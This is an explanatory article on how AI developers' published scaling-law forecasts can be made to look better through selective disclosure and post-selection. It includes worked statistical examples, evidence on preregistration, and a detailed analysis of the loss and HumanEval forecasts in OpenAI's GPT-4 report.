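# Selective disclosure and post-selection in AI developers' published scaling forecasts

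## What is a scaling forecast, and why do developers publish them?

A scaling forecast is a prediction of how well a large AI model will perform, made by training much smaller models and extending the trend in their results. Companies make these forecasts before they commit very large sums to a single training run. Since 2023, a few companies have published a forecast alongside the actual result, usually presenting it as a success. How much a published success proves depends on how the company chose it and what it withheld.

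### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, the developer feeds it text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions on a given text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.30 means that the model assigned the right tokens a geometric average probability of about 10 percent, and a loss of 1.90 means about 15 percent. Developers usually measure loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on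 familiar text by memorising it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs.

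### From small runs to a large one

In 2020 *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, reported that a model's loss falls as a power law in its size, its data and its training compute, so long as neither of the other two holds it back. Under a pure power law every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the results form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law and found that this version fitted images, video and mathematics as well. With compute as the only input it reads:

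L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. The small models used to fit it are called the fitting runs, and the large model whose result the developer wants to predict is called the target model.

Suppose a developer trains three models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs and measures losses of 2.90, 2.55 and 2.30. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.35 and the second by 0.25, which is five sevenths as much. The formula requires that ratio to stay the same, so the next three tenfold increases should lower the loss by about 0.18, 0.13 and 0.09. The predicted loss for a target model trained with 10^25 FLOPs is therefore 1.90. The drops continue indefinitely but add up to a finite total, so the loss can never fall below 1.675, which is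 the floor c. The exponent b is about −0.146.

The target model in this example uses 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest fitting run. This multiple, called the extrapolation ratio, measures how far a forecast extends beyond its evidence.

The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", even a perfect predictor cannot know whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next. Henighan and colleagues interpret c as an estimate of this inherent uncertainty (the entropy of the text), and the rest of the loss as the distance between the model and a perfect predictor. The estimate comes from the fit, and in 2020 they could not get a meaningful value for language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

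The forecast depends a good deal on whether the formula has a floor. The table compares the forecast above with one from a pure power law, fitted to the same three runs by least squares on logarithmic axes.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Measured loss | Curve with a floor | Curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 10^21 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
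| 10^25 (target model) | not yet known | 1.90 | 1.62 |

The curve without a floor comes within 1 percent of every run used to fit it, but it forecasts a loss of 1.62 for the target model, which the other curve never reaches at any amount of compute. The numbers are invented, but the exponents are plausible. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published fits and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all those without a floor, the same as in the right-hand column. For the part of the loss above the floor, it gives an exponent of about 0.154.

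Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the data. If the largest fitting run had come out at 2.31 instead of 2.30, the forecast with a floor would have moved from 1.90 to about 1.96. Chance can easily produce a difference of 0.01 in a run's result. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) cites differences of up to 3.5 percent between models that differ only in their random starting point. Three runs also determine three constants exactly, so no data is left to test the formula. Real studies use more runs, but *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found that most of the papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50. It also found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be reliably extrapolated.

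### Loss, benchmark scores and model size

Developers use scaling laws to answer different questions, and a success with one of them does not carry over to the rest.

Loss on held-out text is the easiest quantity to forecast. It averages over a huge number of tokens, so it changes smoothly with scale, and it is close to what training minimises. However, hardly anyone outside the field cares about it.

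People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, is a set of small programming tasks, and a model's pass rate on a task is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. Benchmark scores can change much less smoothly than loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 percent. Anyone extending the trend from the small models would have predicted that the full model would fail too. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the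 weather on one day. Forecasting a benchmark score is therefore riskier than forecasting loss, and a correct forecast is more impressive.

Developers also ask what model size makes the best use of a given compute budget, since the same number of FLOPs can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Researchers have reached different answers using scaling laws. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large with 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted their laws to more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training tokens should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla beat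 it on a wide range of benchmarks.

Chinchilla's victory over Gopher was a real test of the recommendation, but it tested the direction more than the exact model size. One of the three methods in the same paper put the best size for this budget at 40 billion parameters, well below Chinchilla's 70 billion, and the victory does not show which estimate was closer or whether the fitted formula gives the right loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports an experiment that fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula's loss predictions got worse as the gap widened. A recommended model size is best kept apart from scaling forecasts proper, because it does not predict a score that the target model could hit or miss. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the resulting rule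 of about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for the lowest training loss at a fixed training budget, and a developer that wants a model that is cheap to run will deliberately train a smaller one for longer.

### Why forecast at all?

The plainest reason to forecast is that the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Researchers can try many settings on small models, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once. Developers therefore have to choose the settings in advance, and they can only find them through small runs. This exploration is itself expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a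 tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. The rest included scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

A forecast also makes the spending easier to justify. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, write that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models because a firm can put in a predictable amount for a relatively predictable return, which is unusual in research. They add that forecasts help developers find bugs. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, something is probably broken, and the developers know to look for a bug that appears only at scale.

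Forecasts can also inform decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that having some idea of a model's abilities before training can improve these decisions, and gives this as a reason to forecast abilities as well as loss. The strength of that argument depends on which abilities a developer can forecast. Developers can learn little from a good forecast of loss about whether a model will be able to help with a cyberattack.

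A scaling forecast may not be a good guide to commercial success, because a developer can predict its own scaling curve correctly and still lose to a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model that many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

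### What publication adds

A developer gets all of these benefits even if it keeps its forecast private, so publishing it must serve some other purpose. Two such purposes matter here.

A published forecast is evidence that the method works. If a curve fitted to runs with a thousandth of the compute correctly predicts the target model's result, then a power law held over that range at least once, which is of scientific interest to everyone who trains models. An accurate forecast also makes the developer look competent, because the large run lands on the curve only if the developer chose good settings and avoided serious bugs. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it called the training run "unprecedentedly stable" and described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. Ganguli and colleagues list prestige among the motives for building large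 models, since these models advertise an institution and help it recruit, and a successful forecast can do the same.

That is not improper. But the company that benefits from a good impression also decides what goes into the report, and two kinds of decision can make a forecast look better than it was.

Selective disclosure means publishing only some of the forecasts, results or details that a reader needs to judge a forecast. Developers may withhold information for reasons other than hiding failure, but the reader lacks the same information either way. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or training compute, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, since the company did not want rivals to copy its work quickly.

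Post-selection means choosing which benchmark, subset, metric, fit or run to show after seeing how it came out. It can happen without concealment, for example when a company plots its best result and describes the others in the text. A company can also disclose selectively without post-selection, if it decides before the run to publish only its forecast of loss. Post-selection is a problem because when there are many results to choose from, some will look good by luck.

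The remedy is to register forecasts, which means recording them before the results are known. A dated entry in a company's own files is enough to discipline the company. Public registration also lets outsiders confirm the date and the content. It matters how early in a training run the forecast is made. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated from about a third of the way through its training, so a forecast from the last week of a run may depend little on results from small models. OpenAI evidently had this in mind when it said it forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

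The other extreme is a curve that a researcher fits after all the results are in. If the fit includes the target model, it is not a forecast. If it uses only the smaller models, it is a backtest, which is a legitimate and very useful way to study a method, but the researcher still knows the answer while choosing how to fit the curve. In the invented example, suppose the target model comes out at 1.91. A developer that fits its curve only now will find that the formula with a floor gives 1.90 and the formula without one gives 1.62. It will publish the first, quite possibly believing sincerely that it would have picked that formula anyway. The resulting plot, with a dotted line through the small models and the large one on it, is the same plot that an honest forecast made before the run would have produced.

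## How much better can a forecast look if results are chosen afterwards?

A developer that picks which results to report after seeing them can make a mediocre forecasting method look excellent without misreporting any numbers. The size of the effect depends mostly on how many results there are to choose from. Two short calculations with invented numbers give an idea of it.

### One benchmark out of ten

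Suppose a developer forecasts the target model's score on a benchmark, and its method's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Half of its forecasts will miss by more than 3.4 points, and only about 16 percent will land within 1 point. If the developer named the benchmark in advance and came within a point, readers have some reason to think the method is more accurate than these figures imply.

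Now suppose the developer forecasts ten benchmarks, with independent errors. The chance that all ten forecasts miss by more than a point is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent, so at least one lands within a point about 82 percent of the time. The median error of the closest forecast is only 0.4 points. A report that shows only the closest forecast makes the method look eight times as accurate as it is. The best of ten would have to land within about a tenth of a point to be as surprising as a one-point miss on a single benchmark that the developer named in advance.

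Errors on different benchmarks are probably not independent, though. If a model turns out stronger overall than expected, most of its scores will beat their forecasts. Lin and Lin (2026) give some indirect support in *Balance of Benchmarks*. They summarised each model's results in a single ability score and used it to predict how the models would rank on benchmarks they had held back. The predicted rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones. They studied rankings, not forecast errors, but if scores on different benchmarks move together, the errors are more likely to do so too.

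We can see how much this matters by splitting each error into a part shared by all ten benchmarks and a part specific to one benchmark, while keeping the total standard deviation at 5 points.

| Correlation between any two errors | Standard deviation of the part peculiar to each benchmark | Chance that at least one of ten lands within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 77% |
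| 0.9 | 1.6 points | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |

Correlation between the forecast errors reduces the effect of selection less than one might expect. At a correlation of 0.5, the errors still vary enough around their common part for one of them to land near zero. Even at 0.9, a developer with ten benchmarks is three times as likely to have a near hit to report as a developer with one. Ten benchmarks are equivalent to one only when their errors are almost identical.

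Companies have similarly picked their best scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure how much luck alone could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, so a company that can publish only the higher score can gain rank by chance. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the result with identical copies does not depend on their motives.

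### Publishing the successes

A developer can also select by deciding whether to publish at all. Let a be the share of all forecasts that turn out accurate, by some fixed threshold. Let p be the chance that a developer publishes an accurate forecast, and q the chance that it publishes an inaccurate one. Then a share ap of all forecasts is accurate and published, and a share (1 − a)q is inaccurate and published. Dividing the accurate published forecasts by all the published ones gives

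P(accurate | published) = ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

If half of all forecasts are accurate (a = 0.5), and developers publish 90% of the accurate ones (p = 0.9) and 10% of the failures (q = 0.1), then out of 100 forecasts they publish 45 accurate ones and 5 failures. Readers see forecasts that are 90% accurate, although the method works only half the time.

Readers cannot run this calculation backwards unless they know something about q. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, use an expression of the same form in a model of how scientific claims become accepted. They point out that only the ratio of the two publication rates matters, and that researchers usually have no way to estimate the bias accurately. The same published record, nine successes in ten, fits very different methods:

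| How many times as likely a success is to appear as a failure (p/q) | True success rate (a) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 50 | 15% |

If developers never publish a failure, every published forecast is accurate for any value of a above zero. Even disclosing only the total number of forecasts made would help. Readers who knew that the 45 successes and 5 failures came from 100 forecasts could tell that the true success rate lies between 45 percent (if all the missing forecasts failed) and 95 percent (if they all succeeded). That range is wide, but without the total, the published record hardly limits what the true rate could be.

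Medicine offers a rare case where outsiders know all three quantities. Drug companies must register every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files include trials that never reached a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) traced 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, which by itself raised the share of positive results from 50 to 68 percent. The share that appeared positive in the journals was higher still, at about 81 percent, because ten negative trials were reported as positive after unfavourable outcomes were left out or the main outcome was replaced with a secondary one. Selection within the published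 trials therefore added almost as much as selection between trials.

Machine learning has nothing like the FDA's files, but McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, estimated the bias in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 82 papers that compared their method's speed with standard numerical methods, 76 claimed to be faster. Stronger evidence of bias comes from papers on a family of methods that researchers in the field know to be slow. In a sample of these papers, 8 percent reported the method's efficiency against standard solvers in the abstract, compared with 80 percent of papers on the winning methods. That ten-to-one ratio is close to the invented one above, but it measures what authors put in an abstract, not whether they publish at all, and AI developers may well behave differently.

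### The choices open to an analyst

Even a developer with a single benchmark and a firm commitment to publish has a good deal of room left. Between the training runs and the published plot an analyst makes at least six choices:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Curve form | With or without a floor; one power law or a sum of several |
| Runs kept | All of them, or all but the smallest or the outliers |
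| Metric | Share of answers exactly right, partial credit, or the probability given to the right answer |
| Subset | The whole benchmark, one subject, or one level of difficulty |
| Prompt | Wording, answer format, and the number of worked examples before the question |
| Checkpoint | The final saved copy of the model, an earlier one, or the median of several |

Six choices with two options each make 64 possible analyses. Most of the options are reasonable. In several of the scaling-law papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, researchers dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints or outliers, often for good reasons. Researchers can also show a forecast for a subset of a benchmark, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which plots its HumanEval forecast for one difficulty group.

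Extrapolation magnifies the effect of these choices. In the previous section's invented example, leaving out the floor lowered the forecast loss from 1.90 to 1.62. If the analyst also drops the smallest of the three fitting runs, plausibly arguing that very small models behave oddly, the forecast becomes 1.69. Using a more flexible curve does not solve the problem. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, explain that when an analyst fits a sum of several power laws to a narrow range of small runs, the terms become almost impossible to tell apart, and slight noise in the runs can produce severe errors at larger scale.

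Li and colleagues tested many such decisions by refitting scaling laws to three sets of models, and every decision they examined changed the fit. In one test, the choice of models largely determined the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Fitting only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio for large budgets below 18, while fitting only those with at least 22 put it above 22. Yet only 28 of the 51 papers in their survey described how they fitted their curves, and only 19 came with analysis code.

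A developer can fix the curve form and the fitting runs before the target model exists, which keeps the test fair. But it can easily wait until it plots the results to choose the subset, metric and checkpoint, so outsiders will find it harder to tell when it made those choices.

This can happen without dishonesty, and without running 64 analyses. An analyst who runs only one has still selected it after the fact if a different result would have led to another analysis that seemed just as natural. Psychologists call it p-hacking when researchers let the data guide their decisions towards a statistically significant result, and *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) notes that they may do so unconsciously. McGreivy and Hakim likewise attribute much of the bias in their field to well-intentioned researchers who want to find where machine learning is useful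 and are less interested in reporting where it is not.

### Accurate compared with what?

A 1-point error is impressive only if an uninformed guess would probably have been much further off. Suppose the best small model scores 96 percent on a benchmark. Someone who knows nothing about scaling laws could guess 98 percent for the target model and be off by at most 2 points, unless the larger model does worse than the small one. Suppose that on another benchmark the best small model scores 20 percent and the target model scores 67 percent. Guessing 20 percent for the target model would be off by 47 points, so a forecast error of 5 points there is far more impressive than an error of 1 point on the first benchmark.

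A simple way to express this is to divide the forecast's error by the error of a naive guess and subtract the result from one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the guess scores 0. The forecast in the second example scores 0.89. If the target model reaches 98 percent on the first benchmark, guessing no change misses by 2 points, and a forecast that misses by 1 point scores 0.5. Such ceilings are common. Lin and Lin show that strong models' scores cluster near the top of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 on ARC Challenge has the same problem, because large models score close to the maximum on that set of science questions.

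Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss can also make the forecast look better, because the total includes a floor that training cannot reduce. In the invented example, the forecast loss is 1.90, of which 1.675 is the floor. An error of 0.02 is about 1 percent of the total loss but about 9 percent of the part that training can still reduce.

A skewed metric can have the same effect as a ceiling. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often users of a social network would share a post. A model that predicted whether a post would reach ten shares was right almost 100 percent of the time, while a model trained on the same data to predict the number of shares explained about 35 percent of the variation. Very few posts reach ten shares, so always predicting "no" would also have been right nearly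 every time. The researchers point out that someone who tried both might publish the first as a success and discard the second.

A developer can also choose the naive guess after seeing the results. It could use the score of the largest run used in the fit, a straight line through the last two runs, or the score of a competitor's model of similar size, whichever makes its forecast look best. In the fluid-flow papers, McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 claims to outperform a standard method relied on a weak baseline. They reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method did better in seven.

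### The case for registration, and the case against

Medicine and psychology have responded to these problems with preregistration, in which researchers register their hypotheses and planned analysis. Hofman and colleagues propose a two-stage version for predictive models. Before training, the researchers record the outcome, the metric, any filtering of the data and the baseline. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its details and declare any changes to the plan.

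The strongest evidence in favour comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison of psychology papers in which 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary papers had a positive result. In the formula, the promise makes p equal to q, so the published success rate equals the true one. Some of the gap may instead arise because researchers prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt.

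Registration without a promise to publish does less. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 psychology studies that had been through ordinary preregistration with 193 similar studies that had not, and found no lower share of positive results. One possible reason is that their sample contained only published studies. A researcher who registers a plan and gets a disappointing result can still leave it unpublished, which keeps q as low as before. The record for drug trials is somewhat better. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that journals reported 11 percent of the negative trials of older antidepressants in line with the FDA's verdict, and 47 percent for newer drugs. Registration requirements had tightened in between, in 2005 and 2007, but the newer group had only 15 negative trials,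 and other things changed over those years too. De Vries and colleagues add that researchers still often drop planned outcomes from registered trials or add new ones without saying so, so someone has to compare the paper with the plan.

Critics of preregistration say it hinders discovery. Researchers find better curves by looking at where the old ones miss, and they can't register an idea before they have it. A plan can also hold people to a bad decision. When Hofman and colleagues tried their template on six doctoral students, one registered a method for filling in missing data and later thought of a better one, but kept the worse method because of the plan.

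The usual reply is that registration allows exploratory analysis but labels it as such. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, notes that researchers who use registered reports can still add exploratory analyses once the results are in. McGreivy and Hakim similarly argue that freedom is valuable to researchers but becomes a problem when they make or change decisions after they know the results.

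This reply works especially well for scaling forecasts, because most of the exploring can happen before the expensive run. A developer can try every curve, metric and prompt on its fitting runs and on older models, then register one forecast for each benchmark it cares about. Registering at that point restricts it little. The delay might even help the machine learning community. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that comments on a plan before the experiment should be particularly welcome when computation is so expensive. The published list has to be complete, because registering ten forecasts and revealing one gives the same 82 percent as in the first calculation. If a forecast misses, the developer should still look for a curve that would have worked. That curve's fit to the existing results will be a backtest, but the developer can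 register its forecast for the next model.

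## What did the GPT-4 report forecast, and what did it leave out?

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contains two scaling forecasts, one for the model's loss on a body of computer code and one for its results on some of the HumanEval programming problems. OpenAI plots each forecast as a dotted line fitted to small models, with GPT-4's actual result close to the line, and describes both forecasts as accurate. It does not give the predicted value, the actual value or the error as a number for either. The text around the plots adds some important qualifications, but only in a few sentences of a document of nearly 100 pages.

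| | Loss | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | OpenAI's internal codebase | 23 of 164 problems |
| Vertical axis | Bits per word, from 1 to 6 | Minus the mean log pass rate, from 0 to 5 |
| Compute axis (GPT-4 = 1) | 10^-10 to 1 | 10^-6 to 1 |
| Formula | Power law with a floor | Power law without a floor |
| Largest fitting run | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute |
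| Time of the forecast | Shortly after training began | Before training ended |

### The loss forecast

OpenAI forecast the loss by fitting the formula with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4. These models used "at most 10,000x less compute", a phrase that could describe either the largest or the smallest of them. It must describe the largest, because the plot's compute axis goes down to a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. The extrapolation ratio is therefore at least 10,000. If GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, as some outsiders have estimated, the largest fitting run took no more than 3 × 10^21, or about half a percent of Chinchilla's training compute.

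The choice of formula matters a great deal when a forecast extrapolates this far. In OpenAI's favour, it used an existing formula, which it credits to Henighan and colleagues, and says it made the forecast early in the run, without partial results. But the report includes no dated record of the forecast, so readers cannot check this.

The test data came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which OpenAI describes as a large and convenient set of code tokens that was not in the training data. OpenAI says it chose to forecast loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures. In a 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI researchers said the codebase was still their best held-out test because they know it is not on the internet. Because the codebase is private, nobody else can repeat the measurement. The report contains no forecast of GPT-4's loss on ordinary prose, and readers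 cannot tell whether OpenAI made one.

The vertical axis shows the loss in bits per word, though OpenAI does not define a word here and may mean a token. A loss of 1 bit means that the model gives the right word a geometric average probability of one half, and each further bit halves that probability. GPT-4's loss is just over 1 bit. The axis covers 5 bits, so an error of 0.05 bits would take up only 1 percent of its height, although it would be 4 or 5 percent of GPT-4's loss and a larger share of the part above the floor. Readers can see from the plot that the forecast did not miss badly, but it is much harder to tell whether the error was 1 percent or 3 percent.

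### What readers can recover from the compute axis

Both plots give training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so that GPT-4 is at 1. Write C* for GPT-4's training compute, which is secret, and x for the fraction C/C*, which appears on the axis. Substituting C = C*x into the formula gives

L = a(C*x)^b + c = (aC*^b)x^b + c

The exponent b and the floor c are the same as before. The coefficient of x^b is now aC*^b, and a reader who measures it cannot separate a from C*. It equals GPT-4's predicted loss, at x = 1, minus the floor.

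A reader can therefore estimate b and c by measuring the dotted line with a ruler. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the line stands at 3.00, 1.80 and 1.30 bits when x is 10^-8, 10^-4 and 1. The first drop is 1.20 and the second is 0.50, or about 0.42 times as much. That ratio must equal 10^(4b), so b is about −0.095. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to about 0.36, and the floor, c, is about 0.94. These estimates are sensitive to small measurement errors. If the reader measures the last height as 1.32 instead of 1.30, the floor comes out at 1.00.

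Without a and C*, a competitor cannot work out what loss OpenAI's methods would achieve with, for example, 10^24 FLOPs, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI trains models more efficiently than other companies. Omitting these constants matters very little to someone who only wants to judge the forecast, because rescaling the compute axis doesn't change the extrapolation ratio, the shape of the curve or the distance between the line and GPT-4's result. The missing values for losses and compute fractions are a bigger obstacle. A small table of them would have let readers refit the curve and calculate the error without revealing GPT-4's size.

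### From pass rates to a curve

The second forecast is more ambitious because it concerns something the model can do. Each HumanEval problem gives the model the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do. An answer passes only if the completed function passes all of the problem's automatic tests. OpenAI found that small models' results approximately followed the power law

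−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E_P means the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. To get the left-hand side, take the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, average the logarithms and change the sign. Lower is better, and zero means that the model always solves every problem.

OpenAI does not derive this formula, but *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a very similar one follows from the scaling law for loss. An answer is a string of tokens, and the probability that a model produces it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If each of these losses falls as a power law with the same exponent, so does the sum. The argument also assumes that a single correct answer accounts for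 nearly all of the model's successes, and that the loss on that answer's tokens has no floor, which implies that a large enough model will solve every problem every time.

Averaging logarithms shows progress by small models long before it affects their scores. If a model's pass rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the benchmark score hardly moves, but the mean logarithm rises as much as it would for an increase from 10 to 100 percent. However, the mean logarithm does not determine the score. The table illustrates this with three pairs of pass rates that have the same mean logarithm.

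| Pass rates on two problems | Mean log pass rate | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.18 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A benchmark score is the ordinary average, which can be much higher than the geometric mean but never lower, so even a perfect forecast of the mean logarithm does not determine the score. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on the whole of HumanEval, against 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5, and the report contains no forecast of GPT-4's score. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4 says that the company "successfully predicted the pass rate on a subset" of HumanEval, which readers could easily take to mean an ordinary score.

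The plot's vertical axis runs from 0 to 5. If the logarithms are natural, which OpenAI does not specify, 5 corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of about 0.7 percent. The compute axis covers six powers of ten. The largest run used to fit the curve had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the fitting runs occupy at most the left half of the axis, and the forecast extrapolates across the right half.

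### Twenty-three problems out of 164

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty, and plotted the results for the third easiest bucket. The text does not give the bucket sizes, but the plot's title mentions 23 coding problems, which is 14 percent of the benchmark. Equal buckets would hold about 25 problems each, so perhaps the buckets were slightly unequal, or perhaps OpenAI dropped a couple of problems that one of the small models never solved.

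Dividing the problems into buckets was reasonable. Hu and colleagues' models, for example, improved at very different rates on two HumanEval problems. On the easier one, the pass rate rose from 0.4 percent for their smallest model to 80 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the model with 1.5 billion parameters passed less than 1 percent of the time. A single curve would not fit either problem well. OpenAI also sorted the problems by the performance of smaller models, so GPT-4's results did not affect the sorting.

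OpenAI does not explain why it plotted the third-easiest bucket, or say whether it chose that bucket before or after it had the results. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before the report came out, so OpenAI had plenty of time to look at all six buckets. In the previous section's invented example, the chance of at least one near hit rises from 16 percent with one forecast to 65 percent with six, or somewhat less if the errors are correlated.

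The text partly makes up for this. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for the other five buckets "performed almost as well", and that the main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is a substantial disclosure, because it covers every bucket and includes a miss that OpenAI could have left out. If "almost as well" is a fair description, the forecasting method worked on most of the benchmark and the choice of plot hardly matters. But readers have no numbers to check that description against, and "main exception" suggests there may have been smaller ones. The launch page mentions neither the buckets nor the miss.

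OpenAI does not explain the miss, but because of how the metric is calculated, a single problem on which GPT-4 did much worse than predicted could have caused it. Suppose the forecast is a pass rate of 99 percent on each of 25 easy problems, and GPT-4 achieves this on 24 of them but has a pass rate of 1 percent on the last. The average pass rate falls only from 99 to 95 percent, but the mean log pass rate is 19 times as far from zero as predicted. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem can occasionally get worse with scale.

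Before making these other choices, OpenAI chose to present HumanEval. OpenAI calls it "one such metric" among the more interpretable measures it had developed methods to predict, and the report contains no numerical forecast for any other. The report gives GPT-4's results on seven academic benchmarks and more than 30 exam papers and problem sets, most of which OpenAI may never have tried to forecast. Even so, the published evidence about forecasting GPT-4's abilities comes from part of one benchmark.

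OpenAI also leaves out most of what another researcher would need to repeat the work, including the number and sizes of the fitting runs, the number of answers it sampled and how it fitted the curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that the method behind these forecasts remains undisclosed. With so little detail, even specialists can confuse the loss forecast with the HumanEval forecast. Hu and colleagues write that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's task performance with less than 1/10,000 of the compute, but that figure is for the loss forecast, and the figure for HumanEval was 1/1,000.

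### The 15 hardest problems

OpenAI says it restricted the set of problems because very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate". If a model never solves a problem, its estimated pass rate is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the average for the whole set useless. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once within a large, undisclosed number of attempts.

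Under the formula, the difficulty grows quickly as compute shrinks. If GPT-4 solves a problem 10 percent of the time and k is 0.25, a model with a thousandth of the compute would solve it two or three times in a million attempts. A researcher could measure that rate with enough attempts. A model with a millionth of the compute would succeed about once in 4 × 10^31 attempts, which is too rarely to measure by sampling.

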